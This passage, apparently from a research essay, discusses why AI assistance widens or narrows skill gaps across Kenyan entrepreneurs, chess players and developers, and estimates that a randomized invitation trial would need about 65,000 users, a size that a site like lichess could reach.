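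Payment can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between Kenyan business owners widened even though their own profits were at stake. Another difference is that chess players can't copy their moves from a Stockfish review and project owners can reject bad code, so neither chess players nor code contributors could succeed just by copying. That fits the contrast between the office experiments and the Kenyan one, but not the company trials in which less experienced developers gained more.

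A trial could test the effect of choice by inviting a random half of a website's users to try an AI feature and leaving the rest to find it for themselves. Everyone would still decide whether and how to use it. Most people ignore invitations, so the trial would have to be large. If an invitation raised use by 11 percentage points, as the emails to students in Chile did, and the feature improved the skill of those who took it up by 0.2 SD, average skill among everyone invited would rise by only 0.022 SD. By Gelman's formula, a trial would need about 65,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, and about 260,000 to detect an equally large difference between the effects on stronger and weaker people. A website on the scale of lichess, where people play more than 90 million games a month, could probably run a trial of that size.
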